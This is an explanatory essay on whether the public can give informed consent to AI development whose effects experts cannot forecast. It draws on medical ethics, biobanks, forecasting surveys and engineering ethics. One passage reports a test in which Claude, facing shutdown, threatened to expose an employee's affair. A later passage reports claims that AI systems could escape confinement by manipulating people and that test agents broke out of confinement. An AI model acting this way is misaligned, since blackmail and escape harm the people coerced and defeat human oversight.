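# Can the public consent to AI developments whose effects experts cannot forecast?

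## What is being asked, and what consent normally requires

Public consent to a technology means that the people who will live with its effects agree to its development or use. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors may not operate on competent adults without their agreement, and partly from political theory, where many writers base a government's right to rule on the consent of the governed. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now often appeal to it, objecting that a few firms are developing systems that could change work, science and security for everybody without asking the public. The complaint is harder to answer because the firms' own specialists cannot predict the effects, and anyone who wanted to ask the public would first have to say what people were agreeing to.

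In November 2025 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Altman heads its rival OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025). He had just said that he disliked seeing a few companies make these decisions and that he wanted regulation. In CBS News' own write-up, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he also calls AI "an experiment" on which Anthropic is trying to put guardrails. He may have meant the word loosely, but some of the strictest rules about consent come from experiments on human beings.

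A year later commentators, including Bolt (2026) in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, took up the exchange again. In the same week Amodei wrote that he had always wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) replied that such a process would have to start with whether to build the technology at all, and that no one ever voted on that. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technology without consent. Amodei had said "We need to slow down" in a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least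 six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. A critic can welcome the delay and still ask who outside the company had a say in it.

Lovely's objection is about authority, and it would stand even if Anthropic could predict every effect of its models. The objection about knowledge is separate, because a referendum could give a company all the authority it wanted even if voters did not know what they were authorising.

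### What consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon's cut, for example, would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to another's doing something to them under a certain description. A man who agrees to a physician's touching him as part of an examination for testicular cancer has not thereby agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. The permission extends only as far as the description, which is a problem for consent to any technology that its makers cannot yet describe.

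Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who has heard, and understands, what matters about the proposal. The definition contains four conditions:

- Capacity: the person is able to make the decision. For someone who is not, a proxy or an earlier written directive decides.
- Disclosure: whoever proposes the act tells the person what it involves and what could go wrong.
- Understanding: the person takes this in. A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try again, even if the first explanation was a good one.
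- Voluntariness: nobody coerces or controls the choice.

The consent requirement covers only substantial interventions in a person's body or private sphere, and it can give way when third parties would otherwise face severe danger. It continues to apply after consent is given, so a patient who has agreed several times can still change her mind and refuse. Some people deny that the requirement applies to a general technology at all, since such a technology mostly alters the circumstances people live in and seldom touches their bodies.

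Philosophers disagree about why consent matters, and some of their reasons apply better than others when nobody knows the outcome. One reason is protection. Patients usually judge their own good better than doctors do, and they care about it more. But choosing protects a patient only if she has some idea what each option would do to her. A second reason is respect for autonomy, meaning a person's government of her own life. It faces a similar problem, because an autonomous choice normally requires an adequate grasp of the basic risks. Other writers see consent as a safeguard against deceit, coercion and exploitation. This reason doesn't depend on a forecast, since a company that has no idea what its product will do can still refrain from lying about it. But it does not easily explain why a doctor who has deceived nobody must explain again if the patient has not understood.

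A refusal can also be binding when the same person, knowing as little, could not have given valid consent. If a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because he has the medical facts wrong, medical practice still forbids operating on him against his will. Applied to technology, this would mean that an ill-informed public could not authorise a development but could still block it. That is a large step, because a patient's refusal stops only what would happen to him, while a public's refusal also stops what some of its members want.

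Plato made an early argument against asking the public at all. He wrote that the sick must go to the physician, and that people who want government must go to whoever is able to govern. Medicine now generally requires the patient's consent, and democracies let the public choose who governs. Plato's argument also depends on the physician knowing something useful about what the treatment will do, so whether it applies to AI depends on how much the experts know.

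### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Not knowing comes in several kinds, and they damage consent in different ways.

Risk means that people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Someone who bets on a single number in European roulette has a 1 in 37 chance of winning, and everyone at the table can work that out.

Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no agreed probabilities for them. Someone who leaves a steady job for a friend's new restaurant knows that it may thrive, struggle or close. Her friend, her bank and her mother will each estimate the odds differently, and no statistics will settle their disagreement.

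Ignorance goes further, because the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1935 could have named a few hazards, such as a leak or an electrical fire, but not damage to the ozone layer. Chemists first proposed in 1974 that refrigerant gases could cause that damage.

Policy analysts often group uncertainty and ignorance together as "deep uncertainty", which exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes or cannot list them. A surgeon who faces only risk can disclose everything that matters by stating the probabilities of the outcomes.

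### How far experts can forecast AI

The broadest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in prediction contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel's organisers asked when artificial general intelligence would exist. They defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2039 and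 a 25 percent chance that it happens after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

A middle range of 26 years is wide, and it reflects only a typical expert's own doubt, not the disagreement between experts. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in forecasts across all their questions and found that about half came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own doubt. Probabilities on which experts disagree this much fit the definition of uncertainty.

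The panel is a good source on what informed people believe but a weaker one on dates, because its members forecast opinion, namely whether most panellists will one day agree that general intelligence exists. According to readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers had to correct their first report because they had incorrectly presented a question with similar framing.

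Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the American public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups mostly the same questions. Among staff, 91 percent expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff and 5 percent of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). When the researchers entered the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's beliefs implied US growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent.

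The gap between 2030 and 2050 doesn't measure expert disagreement, because the dates refer to different milestones. A single great discovery is a much lower bar than beating professionals in every desk occupation, and a person could consistently expect the first in 2030 and the second in 2050. Anthropic's staff also work mostly with the tool being forecast, in jobs that suit it, and their money and reputations depend on its success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. Its reviewers thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The larger August sample fixes only the first problem. The survey does show that the people closest to the models expect a different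 future from the people who would have to consent. In both groups, though, those who think AI will do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

Specialists disagree about how much AI now speeds up its own development, which is a further source of doubt. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by METR, examines the question at one company. Thomas Kwa of METR published his own model of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers and noted that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The effect is hard to estimate partly because faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if other work goes no faster.

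Some past forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the experts gave AI systems an 8.6 percent chance of the gold-medal result they achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters gave them 2.3 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the panel's most recent short-range forecast, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

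Forecasters can correct for such a bias, and some have begun to. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimates of AI's impact. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly earlier dates than before and reports somewhat more confidence in them. So experts may be getting better at predicting how fast AI will improve, but the evidence suggests they don't know what effects that improvement will have.

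The panel's experts estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance to an impact comparable with that of electricity, 24 percent to one like that of agriculture and 11 percent to one like the rise of humans. These probabilities don't specify what the change would consist of, and it is hard to see how anyone could list the effects of an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Amodei has said much the same of his own field, suggesting that such systems could change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

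Developers also learn what their models do by trying them. The head of the Anthropic team that stress-tests Claude told CBS News that the team runs as many "weird experiments" as it can to see what happens. In one test, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and found messages about its impending shutdown. It wrote to the one employee who could prevent the shutdown and threatened to expose his affair. Researchers had designed the test to leave Claude few other options, and the behaviour did not recur after changes to the model. This shows only that testing reveals some behaviours, and the tests may have missed others.

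### From a patient to a public

Medical consent comes from one person, who can talk with the doctor. A public has no single voice, and the usual ways of consulting it each fall short. An opinion poll, such as Anthropic's late 2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, records what people think before anyone has explained the issue to them. A mini-public, such as a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly, tries to provide that explanation by having a small group of lay people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and report. One current proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* in Tech Policy Press, would have a randomly selected council choose a few "constitutions", documents that set a model's values, and would reserve federal contracts for companies that adopt one. The council would have real power over how models behave but no say in whether companies build them.

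Such a body may provide legitimacy or only legitimation. A decision has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept it as rightly made. Legitimation is the use of a consultation to make a decision look accepted when the consultation could not have changed it. One practical way to tell them apart is to ask the organisers, before they begin, which answer from the public would change what they do. Lovely accuses the AI companies of legitimation because they invite people to adjust the product but keep for themselves the choice of whether to use the advice.

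Scientists and governments have faced versions of this problem before, with three technologies on which they consulted the public early.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, resembles AI in that its promoters promised a general transformation whose effects nobody could list. But it reached the public slowly, in products such as sunscreens and coatings, while people already use AI systems every day. Human germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. As with AI, many of the people it affects do not yet exist, so nobody can ask them, but each use requires a clinic and prospective parents, which gives the law an obvious place to intervene. Gene drives are genetic changes built to pass to more than the usual half of offspring and so spread through a wild population. They come closest to AI in one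 respect, because a village cannot release altered mosquitoes only among the residents who agreed. But each release happens in a particular place, and researchers can ask the people who live there.

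## What "informed" can mean when nobody knows the outcome

Part of the difficulty would remain even if the public were a single person who was free to refuse. She could ask the developer what would happen if she agreed, but the developer would not know. Some critics of AI conclude that her consent would be worthless, however freely she gave it.

### The argument that nobody can consent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for over a decade, complained in an interview that nobody had taken the time to decide whether people want AI. "Do 8 billion people agree to this experiment?" he asked (The Singju Post, 2026). On his blog, Yampolskiy (2013) had already compared AI with experiments on human beings, pointing out that the law bans or restricts human cloning and some medical and psychological experiments because of what they might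 do to the test subjects. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio now also describes humanity as a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*.

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A person's consent is valid only if she has the information that matters about what she is agreeing to.
2. Nobody has that information about advanced AI.
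3. So nobody can validly consent to advanced AI.

This argument goes much further than the complaint that the companies never asked. If it works, even a referendum with a 90 percent majority in favour would not authorise the companies to proceed. To justify a ban, a critic must also argue that it is wrong to expose people to dangers of this size without their valid consent. Medical research already follows such a rule. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

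Yampolskiy begins his case that nobody has the information by arguing that people cannot predict in detail the decisions of a system more intelligent than they are. If a weak chess player could predict every move of a grandmaster, she could play those moves herself and be as good as the grandmaster. So she cannot predict them all, and he applies the same reasoning to AI. His paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) covers this subject.

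Testing does not fill the gap, as he explained on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). The makers of a tool that books flights can list the ways it might go wrong, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the traveller has to arrive, and check each one. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics.

Even a complete explanation would not help, because people could not understand it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy grants that a summary of the main features behind a model's decision can be useful, but says the only true explanation is the model itself, with its trillions of connections. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, treats the ability to internalise information as a precondition of informed consent.

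With an ordinary drug, patients can wait for more trials and decide later. Yampolskiy thinks waiting makes things worse with AI, because systems become harder to predict as they become more capable. In 2024 he wanted a pause until developers could explain, predict and control their systems, and said the pause would become a permanent ban if they never could. By September 2026 he was calling for an outright permanent ban on general superintelligence.

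### What the chess argument proves

The chess argument is about predicting moves. A weak player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict with near certainty that the grandmaster will win. Yampolskiy accepts this and uses it himself. Similarly, a patient does not know each cut the surgeon will make, but she wants to know whether she will walk afterwards. If a superintelligent system reliably aimed at what people wanted, they could know most of what mattered about the result without knowing any of the steps it would take.

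Unpredictability alone does not establish that nobody has the relevant information. That conclusion also depends on the claim that nobody can control a superintelligent system or know what it will aim at. Yampolskiy compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a single mistake. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws about energy, but nobody has established a comparable law about controlling AI. Yampolskiy has helped to survey about 50 impossibility results that might bear on the question, and he says researchers lack the people to check them all for relevance. He reports that developers hope AI will help them solve the problem when they get there, but they offer no method for doing so.

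His claim also doesn't apply to a good deal of AI. He says people can understand narrow, less complex systems pretty well, and he recommends building them, for instance to work out how proteins fold. His argument doesn't rule out consent to those systems.

For general systems, though, deep uncertainty is enough to cause trouble for informed consent, and the expert forecasts already show that uncertainty without any theorem. The argument then depends on whether valid consent requires a forecast at all.

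### Agreeing to a gamble

Before anyone has taken a new drug, researchers may know what it does to mice and to cells in a dish, but not what it does to people. If consent required a known outcome, the first volunteer could not give it, and neither could most people in later trials. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015), the philosopher of technology Peter Kroes notes, in another context, that experimenters control what they study and the conditions under which they study it, but not the result, since otherwise there would be no reason to run the experiment. Ethicists insist on consent most firmly in experiments on people, where the outcome is normally unknown.

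The first volunteer agrees to a gamble, and she can understand a true description of it: she will take a stated dose of a substance whose effects on people nobody knows, in a stated place, while doctors watch her.

This can be enough because people consent to an act only under some description, as with the cancer examination. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that every action has endlessly many true descriptions and nobody agrees to all of them. Complete information therefore cannot be the standard for consent to a hip operation or to AI. The description must still be true and not "economical with the truth", as she puts it. She adds that many philosophers and lawyers treat consent as defeasible, meaning that any number of circumstances can undermine it and no finite list of conditions guarantees it.

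This weakens the argument that nobody can consent, but it also limits what consent achieves. Someone who agrees to an act does not thereby agree to its consequences. For example, a woman who agrees to a genetic test may not have agreed to receive bad news if nobody has explained what a positive result would mean. O'Neill concludes that people consent, in the required way, "to rather little", and that consent can therefore justify rather little.

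Suppose the volunteer's liver fails. She agreed to take a drug that might cause this kind of harm, so the researchers did not wrong her by giving it to her. But she did not agree to the harm itself, and they still owe her treatment and must pay for it. Similarly, if the public accepted the development of AI under great uncertainty, that would not mean it had accepted mass unemployment, and it could still demand help if unemployment came.

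O'Neill rejects the kind of inference that treats people's use of AI products, or their failure to object, as public consent. It would count people as consenting to everything they do not actively oppose. Their silence may come from not noticing, idleness, cynicism, or fear of the consequences of objecting. The inference is weakest for effects that nobody has yet listed, because nobody has had an opportunity to object to them.

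A defender of the impossibility argument can reply that "unknown" is hardly information, and that a person who agrees to an unknown has agreed to whatever follows. That seems right, but how bad this is depends on how much the person could lose, so consent to the unknown is easier to accept where something else limits the loss. Most writers also treat consent as necessary but not sufficient, though O'Neill notes that some libertarians disagree. On that view, an ethics committee can refuse a trial that volunteers would happily join, so allowing people to consent to gambles does not mean allowing every gamble.

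### Disclosing ignorance

A developer who does not know what effects a proposal will have has to disclose that if it is an important fact about the proposal. Similarly, a medical researcher can disclose everything she knows about a drug, including that she does not know what it will do.

Researchers have to be specific about what they don't know. "There are no known risks" is true of both a drug that a million people have taken safely for years and a powder that nobody has ever tested. A volunteer needs to hear which of the two she is being offered, where the evidence stops, and whether the researchers could learn more by waiting a year. She also needs to hear about disagreement. If one doctor puts the risk of serious harm at 1 percent and another at 19 percent, the average of 10 percent is an estimate neither of them holds. Similarly, giving the public the expert panel's median date of 2050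 for artificial general intelligence without the range around it would make the forecast look far more certain than it is.

Because nobody can tell a trial participant the outcome in advance, the conditions of the trial matter more. She should know who is watching for harm, who can stop the trial, who pays for treatment and who profits if it goes well. None of this requires a forecast, so a developer cannot use ignorance of the outcome as an excuse for leaving it out.

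Disclosing ignorance has the advantage that it can be shorter than ordinary disclosure. O'Neill worries that patients now face more complex information than anyone can absorb, and she does not think more fine print will help. Yampolskiy similarly complains that software users click "I agree" without reading the terms, though a lawyer could tell those users what they don't know. A volunteer who hears "no human being has ever taken this" learns the most important fact about her situation from one sentence.

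A warning becomes part of consent only if the person who receives it can say no. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic acknowledges existential risks in its prospectus, the document that describes the company's risks to investors. An investor who reads this can decline to buy the shares, but a person who doesn't own shares learns something about her future from the same passage without having anything to decline.

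### Broad consent and what it leaves to overseers

Biobanks have faced a version of this problem for decades. They store blood, tissue and health data that researchers use in many studies, often years after the donor gave the sample. Biobanks can't describe these studies to donors in advance because nobody has thought of them yet. Many therefore ask for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to unspecified future research of a general kind, under stated oversight. UK Biobank recruited about half a million volunteers on such terms between 2006 and 2010, for health-related research. Google researchers later used photographs of the volunteers' eyes to train a neural network that estimates a person's risk factors for heart disease, a use nobody could have described to the volunteers when they enrolled.

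Supporters say that this is fully informed consent, because the donor agrees to an arrangement and can know everything important about it. She can know what the biobank stores, what purposes it allows, who approves each study and how she can leave. People often delegate decisions this way, as when they appoint a trustee to manage money for their children without knowing what the trustee will buy. Asking donors to consent again for every study might also leave them less informed, since someone who receives forty requests a year will probably stop reading them.

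Opponents reply that "health-related research" is too vague a description to cover what a donor would care about. She may be glad to help cancer researchers but horrified to help people looking for genes linked to criminal behaviour. If O'Neill is right that consent does not transfer to the more specific aspects of a proposal, agreeing to health research is not agreeing to either study. O'Neill thinks genetic databases make the problem worse, because they combine so much complex data that individuals cannot grasp what is at stake. On this view, donors give something real, perhaps trust or a general permission, but calling it informed consent implies a justification that it does not have. Some opponents want "dynamic" consent instead, in which donors choose study by study through a website.

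In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Many donors believed the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the consent form mentioned the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. After a lawsuit, the university agreed in 2010 to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and to return the remaining blood.

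The wording of the form arguably covered schizophrenia, but that did not help, because the donors had understood something narrower and nobody went back to them before the later studies. Supporters of broad consent can fairly say that the missing part was oversight. If so, they also have to accept that much of the moral justification comes from oversight, and that the value of a signature on a broad form depends largely on the body overseeing the research.

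Donors cannot oversee the research themselves, so that body has to hold researchers to the stated purposes and be independent enough to turn a study down. It should tell donors what their samples have been used for, since a right to withdraw is of little use to people who don't know this. When a proposed use falls outside what donors understood, it has to ask for their consent again. Withdrawal also has limits, because a biobank can destroy a sample but cannot remove its results from published papers.

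Broad consent fits AI in one respect, because a person could agree to a way of governing AI without knowing which systems developers will build under it. A donor doesn't know which studies will come either, but by the time a study goes ahead, a committee has a written plan and can judge what it involves. If Yampolskiy is right about advanced AI, the overseers would be nearly as ignorant when they decide as the public was when it agreed. Broad consent would then do much less, because it relies on handing a decision to somebody who will know more later.

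### Three drugs

In a hypothetical example, a clinic offers a new drug to 10,000 patients with the same painful but nonfatal illness. In one version, the doctors know that the drug causes serious liver damage in 1 percent of those who take it. In a second, they know that it can damage the liver but can only say that the rate is between 0 and 20 percent. In a third, they have no list of possible harms.

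| What the clinic can tell patients | Harmed if all 10,000 take it | Harmed if only 20 take it |
|---|---|---|
| Liver damage in 1 percent | About 100 | Most likely nobody |
| Liver damage in 0 to 20 percent | Anywhere from none to about 2,000 | Almost certainly fewer than 10 |
| No list of harms | Anywhere from none to 10,000 | At most 20 |

A patient who consents to the 1 percent drug accepts a 1 in 100 chance of liver damage. If she suffers it, she has been unlucky, but the clinic has not wronged her. If the clinic knew the true rate was 5 percent, her consent does not cover the damage, because the clinic described the risk falsely.

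Her consent to the 0 to 20 percent drug can cover the whole range if she understands it as a range. The clinic can ask whether she would still take the drug if the rate were 20 percent. If she would, the uncertainty hardly matters to her decision. If she would take it only at 5 percent or less, she is taking a chance on the rate being that low as well as on her own liver being unharmed, and the clinic should make sure she knows that.

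The range matters more to the 10,000 patients as a group than to any one of them. If a patient thinks every rate between 0 and 20 percent is equally likely, her own chance of liver damage is 10 percent, the same as with a drug that reliably harms one patient in ten. The reliable drug will harm close to 1,000 people in the group, and the clinic can hire staff and set aside money for them. The uncertain drug may harm anywhere from none to 2,000, because if the rate is high, it is high for everyone at once. So a risk that looks acceptable to each patient can be a bad one for the people who run the clinic.

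A patient who consents to the drug whose harms nobody can list agrees to take it under the stated conditions and accepts the chance of a surprise, but she does not consent to any particular harm. She still knows the worst case, which is that the drug ruins or ends her own life. Someone who is dying and has no other treatment might reasonably accept that risk. For a patient with a painful but not fatal illness, the risk is not worth taking, and a committee would probably not let the clinic offer the drug to all 10,000.

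### What a limit on exposure can do

Now suppose the clinic gives the unlisted drug to only 20 of the 10,000 volunteers, chosen by lot. However likely the drug is to harm those who take it, it can harm at most 20 people. Each volunteer's chance of being harmed at this stage is therefore at most 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. The volunteers now have a figure they can weigh, although nobody has learned anything about the drug.

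The limit protects the 9,980 people who are not selected. The 20 who are selected face the unlisted drug just as they would without the limit, and they need the clinic to tell them as fully as it can what it does not know.

The small trial also produces information, though less than people tend to think. If none of the 20 suffers liver damage from the drug with a rate between 0 and 20 percent, rates near 20 percent become very unlikely, because a true rate of 20 percent would produce that result only about 1 time in 100. A patient who began by thinking all the rates equally likely should lower her estimate of her own risk from 10 percent to a little over 4 percent. But a drug with a 1 percent rate would produce the same result 82 times in 100. Doctors can notice unlisted harms only if they appear during the trial, so they would miss a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

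All of this depends on the harm staying with the people who took the drug. Suppose the treatment is a modified virus that can spread from person to person. If each infected person infects two more, the total grows from the 20 volunteers to 60 people after one round and 10,220 after eight, which is more than all the clinic's patients. Limiting the trial to 20 volunteers no longer limits the harm. The other people infected never agreed to the trial, and the clinic cannot stop the spread by closing.

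Yampolskiy thinks tests of advanced AI are like the virus. Researchers can run a system on isolated computers, but it can still get out through whoever reads its output, by manipulating that person or passing on something harmful. Isolation "buys you time", he says, but a capable enough system could escape during the test meant to show whether it was safe. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their confinement.

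Harm from AI can also spread without any escape. If 20 law firms out of 10,000 use AI to do the work of junior lawyers and then halve their prices, their rivals will have to do the same or lose clients, and junior lawyers at firms outside the original 20 will lose their jobs. For a related reason, Kroes doubts that introducing a new technology is a genuine experiment. A laboratory scientist can stop an experiment because she stands outside it, but he argues that when a technology depends on laws, institutions and the people who operate it, it becomes hard to find anyone who stands outside the system and controls it.

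Some uses of AI are more like the pill. If 20 schools try an AI tutor and it teaches badly, the damage falls mostly on their own pupils, so their parents are the right people to ask. A missing forecast does not by itself make consent impossible, since 20 well-informed volunteers can agree to take a drug nobody knows anything about. But when the harm can spread, the developer needs the agreement of everybody it might reach, including people who would say no.

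## How a whole public could consent

Engineers and philosophers have debated since the 1980s whether a developer could get consent from everyone a technology might affect, and what could substitute for that consent.

### Engineering as a social experiment

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation. Calculations and laboratory tests always leave something unknown, which engineers learn only after people are living with the result. The neighbours of a new kind of chemical plant are therefore in much the same position as the subjects of a medical trial. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers have the same duty to obtain informed consent.

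This covers only part of engineering. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have only limited experience of operating it. By that test, Google's computerised glasses were an experiment, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but they have very little experience of storing the waste, which has to be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, people have several years' experience of chatbots but none of a system that outperforms professionals in nearly every desk job. Amodei's description of AI as an experiment therefore fits this definition quite well, whatever he meant by it.

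Martin and Schinzinger proposed two conditions to replace personal consent when the individuals an engineering project might affect cannot be readily identified. First, the developer must widely share, in understandable form, the information that a rational person would need. Second, a group that collectively represents many people "of like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk" must consent on their behalf.

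The proposal works best when the people affected are alike. The workers in one factory breathe the same air and use the same machines, so a committee of them can speak for the rest with some authority. Trade unions do something close to this when they negotiate safety rules. The people AI affects have much less in common. An illustrator may lose commissions to the same model that helps a patient's doctors find a drug, while a third person mainly notices the noise of the data centre behind her house. A developer would need a separate proxy group for each kind of person, and would then have to decide what to do if two groups agreed and the third refused.

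### When everyone has a veto

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is a mistake to apply medicine's practice of informed consent to engineering projects, partly because nobody can say precisely whose consent the engineers need. Unlike a clinic with its patients, a company that releases a chatbot has no list of the people whose work or schooling the chatbot will change.

He also objects that informed consent gives each person a veto. That is the rule's purpose in medicine, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it lets a single non-expert overrule her doctors. But if everyone in a town has to consent to a project, one resident can stop it for all the others.

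Suppose a project is so popular that each resident, deciding independently, will agree with probability 0.999. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of residents.

| People asked | Expected number of refusals | Chance that everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.012 | 98.8 percent |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 | 36.8 percent |
| 10,000 | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |

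The town of 10,000 would have an even chance of unanimity only if the probability that any one resident refuses fell to about 1 in 14,400. Neighbours talk to one another, so they do not decide independently, and if their opinions move together, unanimity is more likely than the table shows. But a veto also gives residents a reason to refuse a project they would otherwise accept, because a resident who knows that it cannot go ahead without her consent can ask for money.

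Someone who takes consent very seriously could accept this result and say that a project should not go ahead without unanimous consent, but that rule favours the existing situation, because stopping a project can also affect people without their consent. If one resident blocks a flood barrier, the rest stay exposed to floods, which they never consented to either.

Vetoes cause this problem only where people share a risk. Van de Poel contrasts nanoparticles in sunscreen, where the risk falls largely on whoever uses the cream, with a nuclear meltdown. A company could ask each buyer of sunscreen for informed consent without letting any buyer decide for the others. The same is true of some risks from AI, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice to the adult who asked for it.

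Hansson's remaining objection is that people are asked to consent only once a proposal is finished, when they might have wanted to help shape it. Lotte Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains why this matters more for technology than for medicine. Patients and doctors nearly always agree that the aim is health, so a consent form doesn't need to defend it, but people often dispute the aim of a new technology. When phone companies put up antennas for a faster mobile network, opponents said that the existing antennas were good enough for messages and that the new ones were "games-antennas for addicted consumers". More facts about radiation would not have answered this objection. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a longer procedure than consent to treatment, that the procedure should include whether people need the technology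 at all, and that each individual should have less power to decide the outcome.

AI companies mostly present the public with finished products. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Anaïs Daly (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. She remembers realising that she could choose which stories to read online without knowing why they had appeared. She had no influence over which stories she was offered.

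### Consent by a representative group

Martin and Schinzinger's proxy group avoids giving every resident of a town a veto, but van de Poel asks how the group should decide. If it must be unanimous, each member has a veto. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent.

Suppose 30 percent of a town opposes a project and an organiser draws twelve residents at random, who vote as they already think. All twelve will favour the project a little over 1 percent of the time, but at least seven will favour it about 88 percent of the time. The organiser can therefore make approval very unlikely by requiring unanimity or very likely by requiring a simple majority, so she ought to announce the rule before she draws the names. Even a unanimous vote doesn't show that the whole town agrees. If only 1 percent of residents are opposed, all twelve will favour the project about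 89 percent of the time, even though a hundred people in a town of 10,000 would object.

Van de Poel's second objection concerns the first condition. He thinks the information a rational person would need is sometimes unavailable for an experimental technology, whereas in a clinical trial researchers usually know at least the possible effects. This objection seems weaker than the one about majorities, since a developer who has no forecast can still tell people what gamble they are being asked to accept. But even with perfect disclosure, a majority of the representatives would still be deciding for people who disagree.

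He therefore gives up informed consent as the test but keeps the principle behind it, respect for autonomy. One of the sixteen conditions he proposes instead is approval by a democratically legitimate body. This is a kind of collective consent, in which a group agrees through a procedure such as a vote and the result binds the members who disagree. Some people would call this consent in name only.

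### Asking the voters

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong compares three models of consent. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate system to counter climate change, for example by releasing sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Like advanced AI, it could affect people everywhere, including many who could not opt out, and scientists are deeply uncertain about its effects.

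His first model is explicit consent, in which people directly agree to the decision. He considers it the most straightforward source of legitimacy but very hard to put into practice. Nobody could ask every person on Earth, it is implausible that everyone would agree, and many of the people who would live under the altered climate have not been born yet. It is also unclear how a choice could be voluntary if people cannot opt out.

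A referendum keeps part of explicit consent but requires only a majority of those who vote. Its great advantage is that people are asked and can say no. American voters have recently said no to data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. According to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved a citywide ban in June 2026 by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote can reverse it. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Oliver Trapnell, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local measures in ten states and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others banned all data centres.

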